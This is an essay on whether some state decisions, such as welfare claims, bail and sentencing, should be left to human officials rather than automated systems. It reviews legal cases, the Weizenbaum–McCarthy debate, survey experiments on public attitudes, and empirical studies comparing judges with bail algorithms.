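# Should some government decisions be made only by people? Automated decisions and the value of human judgement

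## The judgement and the question it raises

Public bodies make many decisions about individuals, such as who gets help with rent, who is held in jail before trial, and how long a prison sentence lasts. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or helps an official make it. It may use rules written in advance, a statistical model fitted to past cases, or a language model that reads the case file. Many people think the state should not leave some of these decisions entirely to a machine, even one that makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about that judgement for half a century, starting well before the software was good enough to make it pressing.

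*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses cases from welfare, detention and punishment. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check that drew its data from the web flagged her in error. The mistake came out only because one person took the trouble to look into it. In California, a state judge objected to a proposal to replace money bail (a payment that lets a defendant go home until the trial) with a computed risk assessment. The judge wrote that technology could not replace the knowledge and experience of the people who work in the courts. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on a sentence passed by a judge who had a software-generated risk score available. The court held that judges may look at such a score, but that it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender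 can live safely under supervision in the community.

Governments use software in these matters in different ways. Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without anyone judging the case. Taylor's refusal came close to this until somebody checked it. Software can also provide advice, such as a risk score for a sentencing judge, who still makes the decision and may disagree with the score. Tax and welfare authorities also use software to select cases for review. For example, a program may pick out the returns most likely to contain fraud for an inspector to examine. This selection determines who has to undergo an inspection, but does not decide any question of guilt or money. The question is whether it is permissible for a state to use software in these ways, especially for full automation, not whether the software has interests of its own.

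### What the judgement claims

The judgement is that, for some state decisions, there is a reason against full automation other than worse outcomes. Outcomes here include whether the decision is correct, what it costs, how long it takes, and how the person it concerns and everyone else fare afterwards, but not the mere fact that a machine decided. If that fact counted as an outcome, anyone could redescribe any objection to machine decisions as one about outcomes, and the judgement would be false by definition.

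Much of what makes people angry about automated government therefore does not test the judgement. The check that flagged Taylor was wrong, and someone who cared only about correct decisions would object to it as strongly as anyone. The same is true of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of welfare debts that many recipients did not owe. To test the judgement, we have to imagine a system whose outcomes are at least as good as those of officials in every respect, and ask whether there is still any reason to object to it.

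What could remain depends on how a procedure can be valuable. At a hearing, for example, a claimant might tell an official about her illness. The hearing has instrumental value if it leads to better outcomes, perhaps because she mentions an operation missing from her file. It has procedural value if there is something good in deciding this way whatever the outcome, so that refusing to hear her would be a loss even if the hearing could not have changed the result. Relational value lies in how people stand to one another, for example as equals or as people who must answer to each other. An official who has to face the claimant and justify a refusal stands in a different relation to her from one who never learns her name.

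Procedural and relational value often occur together, but not always. Someone might value hearings as part of a fair procedure without minding who, or what, conducts them, whereas a defender of relational value cares very much who does. Either kind of value would support the judgement if that value turned out to require a human decider. Instrumental value cannot support it, since a good enough machine would also provide that value.

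### What "accurate" presupposes

Accuracy is how often decisions match the correct answer under a stated standard, such as the legal test for a benefit. Anyone who calls a machine more accurate than officials assumes that each case has a correct answer regardless of who decides it, and that someone can determine that answer well enough to check both sets of decisions.

The supposition is clear for a factual test. If a rule gives a heating allowance to every household whose income last year fell below a certain figure, an auditor with the bank records could identify the wrong decisions. Predictions are harder to check. Whether a defendant would return for trial has an answer, but a court learns it only for the defendants it releases. Even an accurate prediction doesn't settle the decision. Suppose a score correctly predicts that 15 in every 100 defendants of a certain kind will fail to appear.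 How high that number must be before the state may detain one of them can't be determined from records of past appearances, because it depends on what liberty is worth.

The supposition becomes unclear where the law leaves discretion, meaning that an official can use judgement to choose among permitted outcomes. If a statute allows between two and five years for an offence, two careful judges who have read the same file might give three years and four. There may be a single right sentence that at least one of them has missed. Accuracy would then still have a meaning, but there would be no agreed right answer to check against. A programmer who scores the machine against past sentences measures how closely it matches the judges, including any faults in how they usually sentence.

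Or the law may permit both sentences. Any sentence within the range would then be correct, and a program that picked a number between two and five at random would be perfectly accurate. Nobody would want such a program as a judge, so people must want more than accuracy from judges in these cases. Huq, who is otherwise sceptical of a right to a human decision, sets a similar limit. He would keep machines out of decisions that involve morally charged judgement and decisions where there is no "tractable parameter" to predict, such as those about employees whose performance nobody has a good way to measure.

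### Ten thousand disability claims

An invented case helps separate the question from doubts about whether the machine works. An office decides 10,000 disability claims a year, and each has a right answer under the legal test. Real disability tests are less clear-cut, since they tend to mix medical fact with a view of what work somebody could reasonably do. Officials get 900 claims wrong and a machine gets 600 wrong. The machine corrects 400 of the officials' errors and makes 100 new ones.

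| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officials right** | 9,000 | 100 | 9,100 |
| **Officials wrong** | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| **Total** | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

The error rate falls from 9 per cent to 6. Assume also that the two ways of deciding cost the same and take the same time, and that their errors are equally serious and affect the same sorts of people. If any of these assumptions is false in a real office, the office has an ordinary reason, based on outcomes, for or against using the machine.

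The choice of decider changes the result for only 500 claimants, of whom 400 would get the correct decision only from the machine and 100 only from the officials. The other 9,500 get the same result either way, so they are the best test of whether there is a reason against full automation that does not derive from worse outcomes. Consider a woman among the 9,000 whose claims both would decide correctly, and suppose that she gets her benefit. Such a reason ought to apply to her as well, unless its defender can explain why only refusals call for a person. Yet she has her money on time, and it is hard to say what she could complain of. It is easier to see a complaint in the case of a man whom both would wrongly refuse. He loses the same sum either way, but one may still think it matters whether a person considered his claim.

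People who share the judgement can disagree about how much weight such a reason has. The mildest view is that there is a pro tanto reason against automating, which is a reason with real weight that other reasons may outweigh. Someone who holds this view can tell the office to install the machine, because avoiding 300 wrong decisions a year matters more, and still think that the claimants have lost something. Someone who believes in an absolute bar thinks the office may not automate however large the gain, even if the machine made six errors instead of 600.

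Another option is to treat a human decision as a right that the decision subject, the person whose liberty, benefit, status or punishment is at stake, can claim or waive. If 2,000 claimants, typical of the rest, insisted on an official, the office could expect 180 errors among them and 480 among the remaining 8,000, or 660 in all. That is 60 more errors a year than if every decision were automated, all of them among people who had chosen to run the risk.

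A pro tanto reason for human decisions, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, does not by itself establish a right to a human decision or a bar on automated ones. Which of these it could support depends largely on whose interest it protects. A claimant can presumably waive a hearing that exists for her own sake. But if the objection to machine sentencing were that punishment has to come from the public, an offender could not waive it, because the interest would not be his.

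Legal proposals divide along similar lines. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 survey of these proposals, distinguishes between a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a ban on machines making particular kinds of decision. A person can choose not to use either right, but a ban applies regardless.

Huq tested four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the lack of reasoned and individual consideration, and harmful effects on society at large. He concluded that none justifies such a right in general. This counts heavily against a right covering everything a state might automate, but less against the judgement itself, which is only that there is a reason for people to make some decisions.

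### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first to state the dispute sharply. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated some of a psychotherapist's conversation, and was disturbed by how much other people read into it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give certain tasks to computers. His argument depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book describes deciding as a computational activity that someone can ultimately program. Choosing is the product of judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In these terms, a clerk who applies an income limit is deciding, while a judge who settles on a sentence of three years rather than four is choosing.

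In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) summarizes the book's argument. First, it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, or to cause others to do so. Second, computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

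John McCarthy, who headed Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, attacked the claim about understanding. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. But he argued that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world through a different history from a human being's, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that people who cannot hear, speak or see still develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The example gives his position some support but is hardly decisive, since a deaf and blind child still has a human body and grows up among people.

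McCarthy's confidence extended beyond this example. According to Spectrum Computing's *Idle Worship*, a magazine review, Weizenbaum's book quotes him as saying that people had not formalised every aspect of the real world only because they lacked a powerful enough logical calculus. A decade later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's second round*, McCarthy (1986) still placed no limit on how well people might come to understand human beings and build that understanding into a program. If he was right, a programmer could in principle give a machine everything a judge knows about people, or the machine could learn it.

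This matters less to the judgement about government than it seems to. If a machine decides claims badly because it understands people poorly, that is an objection about outcomes, and the disability example has already set it aside. Weizenbaum's premise about whole persons would remain, and his exchange with McCarthy about psychotherapy is more relevant to it. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy could not see what was wrong with therapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and asked what harm this did to the patient and the surgeon. McCarthy counted the harm to the patient as part of the result, preferring to say that lobotomy does not cure anyone, because (if its critics are right) it destroys essential parts of the personality.

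The same argument works against Weizenbaum's stated fear that a machine's patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that the resulting image of what it means to be human would badly damage human culture. These are effects, though diffuse ones, so someone who judges decisions only by their outcomes can take them into account. They have more trouble with Weizenbaum's other claim, that treating someone as less than a whole person is in itself dehumanising.

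Weizenbaum called this simply a statement of fact. Buchanan objected that it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous, as in voting, and one could add that a claims office may work better if it ignores who is asking. He also objected when Weizenbaum, writing about dangerous research, suggested that the duty not to treat everything as an object was a reason that should not even need stating. Buchanan preferred an older formula from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1964 proposed to "render unto man the things which are man's" and to leave the computer its share. That is sensible advice, but it leaves open which things belong to people and which to the computer. If an office kept its officials even though this meant 300 more wrong decisions a year, it would owe the people wronged by those decisions an explanation of what they had gained from the officials' judgement.

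## What people say when asked, and why they may say it

The office could answer that it kept its officials because most people want officials to decide. Researchers have tested such claims by describing a decision to hundreds or thousands of people, telling some that a person makes it and others that a machine does, and comparing their responses. In the two largest sets of experiments described here, people prefer the human decider, sometimes by a wide margin. Their reasons are less clear. Some may expect the machine to make more mistakes, which is a worry about outcomes.

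### Parole, surgery and a missile strike

Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. The participants lived in the United States and Canada and answered through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. In most of the studies, half the participants read that a person would make a certain decision, and half read that a computer would. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was appropriate for that person or computer to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray reversed the score for the last answer, averaged all three, and called the result permissibility.

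The parole study comes closest to a government decision. Some of the 241 participants read about CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions. Others read about a state committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives. On average, participants rated the committee 3.42 for permissibility and CompNet 1.80. Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 1.61, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium.

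However, the wording favored the committee. Readers learned that its members were experts but nothing comparable about CompNet. They also read that parole depends partly on the convict's remorse and on emotional testimony from victims, which most people would expect a computer to handle badly. The wording did not include how often the committee or CompNet got parole decisions right.

Bigman and Gray saw that their participants might simply expect machines to make worse decisions, so they ran further studies in which they told participants how the decision had turned out.

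| Decision | How it turned out | Human | Machine | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in a car | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Missile strike on a suspected terrorist | Misses him, kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

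Bigman and Gray first described the machine in the surgery and missile stories as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". This could have biased the answers, so they repeated the missile study without the phrase. The gap was a little smaller but still very large (d = 1.03). A further study with 485 participants compared a failed strike with one that killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. Success raised the ratings of both deciders but did not narrow the gap between them by a statistically significant amount.

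The clearest of these cases is a successful operation. A car has hit a child called Jason, and surgery might save him from paralysis but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. In one version a doctor decides to operate, and in the other a computer does. Jason regains control of his body in both, yet participants found the decision less acceptable when the computer made it.

Bigman and Gray conclude that people's aversion to machines making decisions does not come only from assuming that machines will decide worse, but this doesn't quite follow from their results. Participants judged whether the computer should make decisions of this kind, and one success is weak evidence about the next case. Someone who learns that a drunk driver got home safely may still think that he should not have been driving. The study could rule out worry about outcomes only if participants believed that the machine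 had a good record over many cases.

People mind much less if the machine only advises. Bigman and Gray asked 100 participants who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from the computer. The last option was attractive because it seemed to offer any advantage the computer had with no drawback, but about a third of participants still did not want the computer's advice.

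### John Smith loses his case

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the law professors Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked whether a procedure was fair rather than whether it was permissible. Their samples were larger and matched the American population in age, gender, race and politics. In their first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read one story about a man called John Smith. Either an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court denies him bail on a drugs charge, or a court gives him the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter. John loses in every version, but the versions differ in whether a person or an algorithm decides, whether John can speak at a hearing, and whether anyone can work out how the decider reached the result.

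Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and gave the algorithm 0.47 points less on average. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 people and only the bail story, and found a gap of 0.58 points. These gaps are small compared with those Bigman and Gray found, perhaps because participants in these experiments read favourable descriptions of both deciders. The text presented the judges as very experienced and the algorithm as statistically advanced, and credited both with predicting "to a very high degree of accuracy".

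In the hearing before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm then assessed his credibility and emotions. People thought the procedure was fairer with even this strange hearing than with none. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised the average fairness rating by 0.29 points across human and algorithmic deciders. An interpretable decision, which followed a flowchart that John could check for himself, raised it by another 0.30. Together, these gains are about as large as the gap between human and algorithm. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision and a human judge who did neither.

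They call this "algorithmic offsetting", and they see no evidence that human judges have a fairness advantage that machines could never match. The finding would interest a tribunal whose overworked members now decide cases from documents alone and explain little. But the comparison gives the machine a better procedure than the human judge, and the gap returns if the human judge also holds a hearing.

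The estimates suggest that hearings may widen the gap in ratings between human and algorithmic procedures that are otherwise identical. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised the human judge's rating by 0.36 points and the algorithm's by 0.23. In the first experiment, the increases were 0.47 and 0.13. Neither difference is statistically significant, so both may be due to chance. To narrow the gap, a hearing would have to raise the algorithm's rating more than the judge's, and the estimates don't show that in either experiment.

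### Where the preference is weaker, and where nobody has looked

Chen and colleagues found no clear sign that people insist more strongly on a human decider as the stakes rise. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, but the increase was not statistically significant. They see a striking similarity between the scenarios, but the evidence for it is weaker than that, because the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sentencing gap twice as large as the refund gap. The scenarios also differed in more than their stakes. The refund depended on whether there was a smudge on a lens, while the sentence required a view of John's character and culpability.

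The type of task seems to matter more to people when they discuss automated decisions at length. Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers, most of whom worked for Google or the polling company Ipsos, explained how artificial intelligence works and then discussed its use in stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scoring and law enforcement. Participants thought artificial intelligence was good at mechanical tasks and at following rigid criteria, but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgement. They also valued "negotiability", the researchers' term for being able to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system.

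Some of this is an interest in outcomes. An applicant who can talk a clerk into accepting a late form gets the benefit, and that may be the only reason she likes clerks. Sixty people in five groups can't show how common any of these views are, and Woodruff and colleagues warn against comparing the countries on this basis. They also describe earlier citizens' juries in Britain, in which members of the public heard expert evidence before considering a policy question. Those jurors ranked accuracy above explanation in healthcare but not in the other situations they considered. Perhaps a patient mostly wants to get well, while a rejected job applicant also wants to know the reason for the rejection.

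People may favour the machine for some tasks. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted computers over human experts on objective questions. The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) notes that court procedures can seem fairer when software gathers the initial information. It says the reason is unclear, but suggests that people may fear a judge who forms an opinion first and then looks for facts to support it.

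People who distrust officials may not prefer machines. Chen and colleagues asked their participants how much they trusted legal authorities, and used the answers to adjust part of their analysis. They reasoned that someone with little trust would probably suspect any judge, human or algorithm, of ignoring the facts. That seems right, since the same authorities would choose and run the algorithm. Someone who thinks officials are prejudiced may also expect them to buy prejudiced software.

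Starke, Baleis and colleagues reviewed 39 empirical studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), and the version published a year later, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (2022), covers 58. They found that researchers had defined and measured fairness in very different ways, which makes it hard to combine the results into one figure. Almost all the evidence came from Western democracies. Earlier work had mixed results, with some people averse to algorithms and others appreciative of them, so Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues pooled 21 studies from business and management, with 7,818 participants, in *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Results about employers are only a rough guide to what people want from the state, because an applicant who dislikes a company's hiring software can often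 apply elsewhere, while a prisoner seeking parole cannot.

### Telling people that the machine is better

Very little of this research tests the judgement itself, because participants seldom learn that the machine decides at least as well as people do. Chen and colleagues described both decision-makers as highly accurate but never said the algorithm was better. Bigman and Gray did say this in their last study, but that study is about Jason's operation, not a government decision.

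They asked 201 people to choose between the doctor and the computer. Some read that both succeeded in 75 per cent of cases, and only 7 per cent of this group chose the computer. The others read that the doctor succeeded in 75 per cent of cases and the computer in 95 per cent, and 72 per cent of this group chose the computer.

These answers roughly fit the view that there is a reason to have a human decide, but one that can be outweighed. When the success rates are equal, nothing outweighs that reason, so the doctor decides. Most people switch to the computer when it would save many more children. The remaining 28 per cent kept the doctor, even though this apparently meant 20 fewer successes in every 100 operations. Some of them may believe that machines should never make this kind of decision.

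Yet the 7 per cent does not show that the reason is strong. Participants had to choose somebody, and if the options are otherwise equal, a slight preference for doctors is enough to decide the choice. The figure would be much the same if everyone thought a human decision was worth only a single point of success.

Another possible explanation is that some participants may doubt the stated success rates. For example, one participant reads that the doctor and the computer each succeed 75 times in 100, but she believes the computer's true figure is 70, so she picks the doctor. When the computer's stated figure is 95, she assumes it is really 90 and picks the computer. Another participant believes every figure but thinks having a human decide is worth five points of success, so she makes the same choices. Only the second participant values having a human decide apart from the success rate, but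 the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

A better experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers would raise the machine's stated success rate in small steps, rather than in one large step as Bigman and Gray did, and ask people what rate they actually believed, as Chen and colleagues did. Anyone who still chose the human while believing that the machine was better would be a much clearer case of preferring human judgement for reasons other than accuracy. Researchers should also use a decision such as a benefit claim, and ask whether the claimant has lost anything if an auditor later confirms that the machine was right. Neither the permissibility scale nor the fairness question measures this.

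In a second version of Bigman and Gray's study, each of 482 people rated only one decision-maker, either a doctor or a computer. They read that doctors succeed in 75 per cent of cases on average, and that the one they were rating succeeded in either 75 or 95 per cent. Doctors scored 2.94 for permissibility and computers 2.49, and the success rate made no detectable difference to either score. The computer with a 95 per cent success rate scored 2.63, below the average doctor, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

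Bigman and Gray treat this indifference as a sign of how hard the aversion is to change. But participants were just as indifferent to the skill of the doctor. Sensible people think it matters whether a surgeon's decisions turn out well 75 or 95 times in 100, so participants were probably not rating how well the decider decides. They may have been rating its right to decide, just as a mediocre judge has a right to pass sentence that a brilliant passer-by lacks. That would support a defender of the judgement. Or they may have overlooked the number, which is easy to do in a short online task when nothing prompts a comparison.

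### Discounting the judgement because of its causes

Even if some people do make the judgement, and would stand by it if they fully believed in the machine's record, a critic can still argue that this is no evidence that they are right. If a man believes a house is dangerous because he dreamed it, his belief gives us no reason to avoid the house, although it may be dangerous. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

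A critic who applies this argument to automated government would say that people oppose machine decisions because they find machines unfamiliar, doubt the accuracy claimed for them, or believe that machines have no minds. The critic would add that none of these causes is sensitive to moral reasons, so people would oppose machine decisions whether or not there was anything wrong with them, and their opposition should therefore carry little weight. For each proposed cause, the critic has to show both that it produces the opposition and that it has no connection with what makes decisions right or wrong.

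**Unfamiliarity.** People seem more willing to let a computer make a decision if they have seen computers make that sort of decision before. Bigman and Gray suggest, without testing it, that people in Japan might object less because they may be more used to robots. They also acknowledge that they never compared moral decisions with other decisions. Their data therefore don't rule out that the same participants would have been reluctant to let a computer make any new kind of decision.

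If unfamiliarity is the main cause, the preference for human judges should be fading. Chen and colleagues collected their last answers twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the workshops and the parole study are older. Their participants had to imagine a machine that listens to a defendant and weighs what he says. Many people have since described their own problems to a language model and received a reply that seemed to take the details into account. The older experiments can't show what people would now say about John Smith's bail, but anyone could find out by repeating the experiment with the same story.

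A smaller gap would support the claim about causes, but it would not show which answer was mistaken. People get used to harmless things that once frightened them, such as lifts without an attendant, but they also get used to things they were right to resent, such as employers reading their messages. The critic therefore can't assume that familiarity has corrected an error, because it may have weakened a sound objection.

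**Doubt about accuracy.** The critic's causal claim has good support here. Chen and colleagues found that participants estimated the algorithm to be less accurate than the judge, although the text praised both. They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fairness gap in the bail experiment was explained by particular beliefs. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 per cent of the gap, and beliefs about whether the decider had considered all the relevant facts accounted for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the decider had understood John's perspective accounted for only 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John felt he had been able to make his arguments accounted for 2 per cent.

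Robodebt's false debt notices gave people reason to doubt official claims about software. Someone who objects to automated decisions because of this doubt isn't biased, but she is objecting to bad outcomes, so the critic is right not to count her among the judgement's supporters.

According to the model, if participants had thought the two deciders equally accurate, the gap would have shrunk from 0.59 points to 0.42, so most of it would have remained. Chen and colleagues could randomly assign people to a judge or an algorithm, but they could not assign beliefs about its accuracy, so the estimate depends on an assumption they describe as strong and impossible to verify. Beliefs about thoroughness are also hard to classify. Someone may want a thorough decider because it will make fewer mistakes, or because they think a person's case deserves full consideration even when a quick look would give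 the right answer.

**The belief that machines lack minds.** Bigman and Gray favour this explanation. They asked participants to rate each decider's ability to think, plan and communicate (agency) and to feel such things as pain, fear and compassion (experience). In the parole study, CompNet scored 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the committee scored close to 4 on both. A mediation analysis attributed roughly half of the permissibility gap to agency, about a tenth to experience, and the rest to neither.

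People thought the computer weakest at feeling, but this explained little of their objection to computers deciding parole. It explained no detectable part of the objection in the successful surgery, though it explained more in both failed decisions and in the missile studies generally. Agency was the main explanation in the parole case. But the measure of agency included, among other things, whether the decider was intelligent, had foresight and could think things through. A participant who gave CompNet low marks may only have meant that it was not clever enough for the job. That would again be a worry about outcomes, and would fit Chen and colleagues' findings about accuracy and thoroughness.

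Bigman and Gray also tried to change the suspected cause. They played 240 people a recording of the hospital computer, which either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said in an expressive voice that it did. The expressive voice raised the average rating for experience from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility rose from 2.29 to 2.43, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Bigman and Gray think that a machine with feelings may have unsettled people, cancelling out any gain. Most people may also still see a machine that scores 1.95 out of 5 as having hardly any feelings, in which case the study didn't really test the idea.

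Even if the belief about minds does produce the judgement, the critic's other premise, that this makes the judgement unreliable, is doubtful. A widow who learns that software wrote and sent her letter of condolence, without anybody knowing of her loss, might be disappointed because nobody was thinking of her. It would be odd to call her reaction unreliable because it results from her belief that software has no mind. That belief is her reason for being disappointed, and it is a good reason if it is true and if she wanted someone's sympathy.

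A claimant might similarly object to an automated refusal because nobody considered her case, nobody can answer for the result, or nobody showed her respect. With any of these objections, she would be treating the absence of a mind as morally relevant. The critic may reply that a benefit decision is not a letter of condolence, and that she is entitled only to the right amount of money. That may be so, but it is the question in dispute. To show that the psychological cause of her objection has no connection with moral reasons, the critic would first have to win the argument about what people are owed, and would then no longer need the psychology.

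This defence makes the judgement depend on a belief about machines that could be false. If it is, the objection would no longer apply to a machine with the right sort of mind. People are also not good at telling whether a machine has such a mind. The expressive and flat voices belonged to the same imaginary hospital computer, but a short recording was enough to change what listeners thought it could feel. A government that wanted its software to be popular could give it a warm manner without changing anything relevant to the moral question.

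A critic who discounts opposition to machines because of where it comes from has to treat support in the same way. Chen and colleagues remark that people tend to think of algorithms as bound by rules and less capricious than humans, and that this may be wrong. If it is, some of the approval of machines also has a suspect cause. A consistent critic would then have to ignore both opposition and support, which would not show that the judgement is false.

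### What public opinion can settle

These surveys cannot establish whether automated sentencing is acceptable. Large majorities have approved of unjust procedures, and the respondents were bystanders whose own liberty and income were not at stake. Their answers can still point to features worth examining. For example, the finding that a hearing improves people's opinion of a machine is useful because one might have predicted that they would find the hearing pointless. That finding does not show whether a hearing does anything for the person who speaks.

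Public opinion of a procedure can also affect its outcomes. Chen and colleagues point to research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. If defendants were less willing to keep to bail conditions set by an algorithm, a court would have a practical reason to keep its judges. That reason would be fairly shallow, because it would disappear if the public changed its mind, whether because of a good argument or a successful advertising campaign.

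Chen and colleagues also suggest that the public's sense of fairness may deserve some weight for its own sake, though not necessarily decisive weight. This has some appeal in a democracy, where citizens are entitled to a say in how their courts and benefit offices work. But citizens can have the right to choose a procedure and still choose a bad one. If most voters wanted officials to decide disability claims, that might give a legislature the authority to keep officials in that role. A claimant who was wrongly refused by an official, but would have been paid under the automated system, could accept that authority and still ask what justified the choice.

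## The case for the more accurate decider

A claimant who loses her benefit through an official's mistake has the makings of a strong argument against the judgement:

1. A state that wrongly denies someone a benefit, or wrongly detains them, does that person a grave wrong.
2. Deciding by machine would cause fewer such wrongs than deciding by official.
3. Nothing that people gain from a human decision is worth the extra wrongs.
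4. So the state should use the machine.

Someone who thinks there is some reason to keep officials can accept all four lines, because the third line is only that other reasons outweigh this one.

Suppose for now that every mistake in the disability office is a wrongful refusal. The 400 people whom only the machine would pay can complain if the office keeps its officials, and the 100 whom only an official would pay can complain if it switches to the machine. Any one of these complaints is as serious as any other, because each person was entitled to the benefit and would have received it under the other available method. The obvious way to settle the matter is to count the complaints, which favours the machine by 400 to 100.

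Before the year begins, every claimant faces a 9 per cent chance of a mistake from the officials and a 6 per cent chance from the machine, so all of them have the same reason to prefer the machine. This argument doesn't require adding up the complaints of different people, which some philosophers refuse to do because nobody suffers the total.

That reply fails if the risks are unequal. Suppose 500 of the claimants have rare illnesses, and officials get 45 of their claims wrong while the machine gets 120 wrong. With the machine, their risk of a wrong decision rises from 9 per cent to 24 per cent, while everyone else's falls to about 5 per cent. The lower average does not answer their complaint. But the complaint is only about their own claims, so the office could meet it by sending just those claims to officials. It would then make 525 mistakes, fewer than the machine would make alone.

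### Evidence from bail hearings

Much of the research on whether machines make fewer mistakes than people concerns bail, where later events can show whether a prediction was right. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with an algorithm that predicted what each defendant would do if released.

Courts learn only how released defendants behave, so a simple comparison of judges with an algorithm can mislead. Suppose judges release 80 of 100 defendants with the same written record, and 12 of the 80 fail to appear. A researcher might assume that the same 15 per cent of the 20 in jail, or three people, would have failed to appear if released. But the judges also saw the defendants in court. If they jailed those who seemed likely to flee, the true number might be ten, and the researcher would wrongly credit the algorithm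 for releasing people who would have absconded. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data come from the system that the researchers hope to improve.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this problem because the courts assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges' releases showed how people whom a strict judge would have jailed tend to behave. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved. Bail also suited the comparison because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so they were not supposed to jail a low-risk defendant for another reason, such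 as retribution.

In simulations of bail decisions, an algorithm could cut the crime rate by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people than judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. *Man and Machine*, a review of this research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people accused of something minor and jailing safe people accused of something serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges would have reduced crime more than they did.

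Later work is less one-sided. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported. Using an algorithm only where judges made such mistakes gave better results than the judges alone, but whether using it for every decision was also better depended on how one valued the outcomes.

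In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in another US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they did, 90 per cent performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10 per cent, about six of the 62 judges in the study, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have used information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. A defendant would do better with one of those six judges than with the algorithm, but defendants don't choose their judges.

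In the best-designed test so far, a risk score made worse decisions than a judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) randomly varied whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. In interim data on 1,891 cases, seeing the score did not detectably improve the judge's decisions. The paper also estimated that the score alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about failure to appear and violent crime, in particular by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but it dated from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

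These results conflict less than they seem to. The New York algorithm was a flexible model that researchers built for a simulation, while the Dane County score is a simple points system of the kind courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results, and that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on what courts do. The premise that machines cause fewer wrongs is therefore true of some machines in some courts. A disability office could not use the New York figures to show that its own software causes fewer wrongs.

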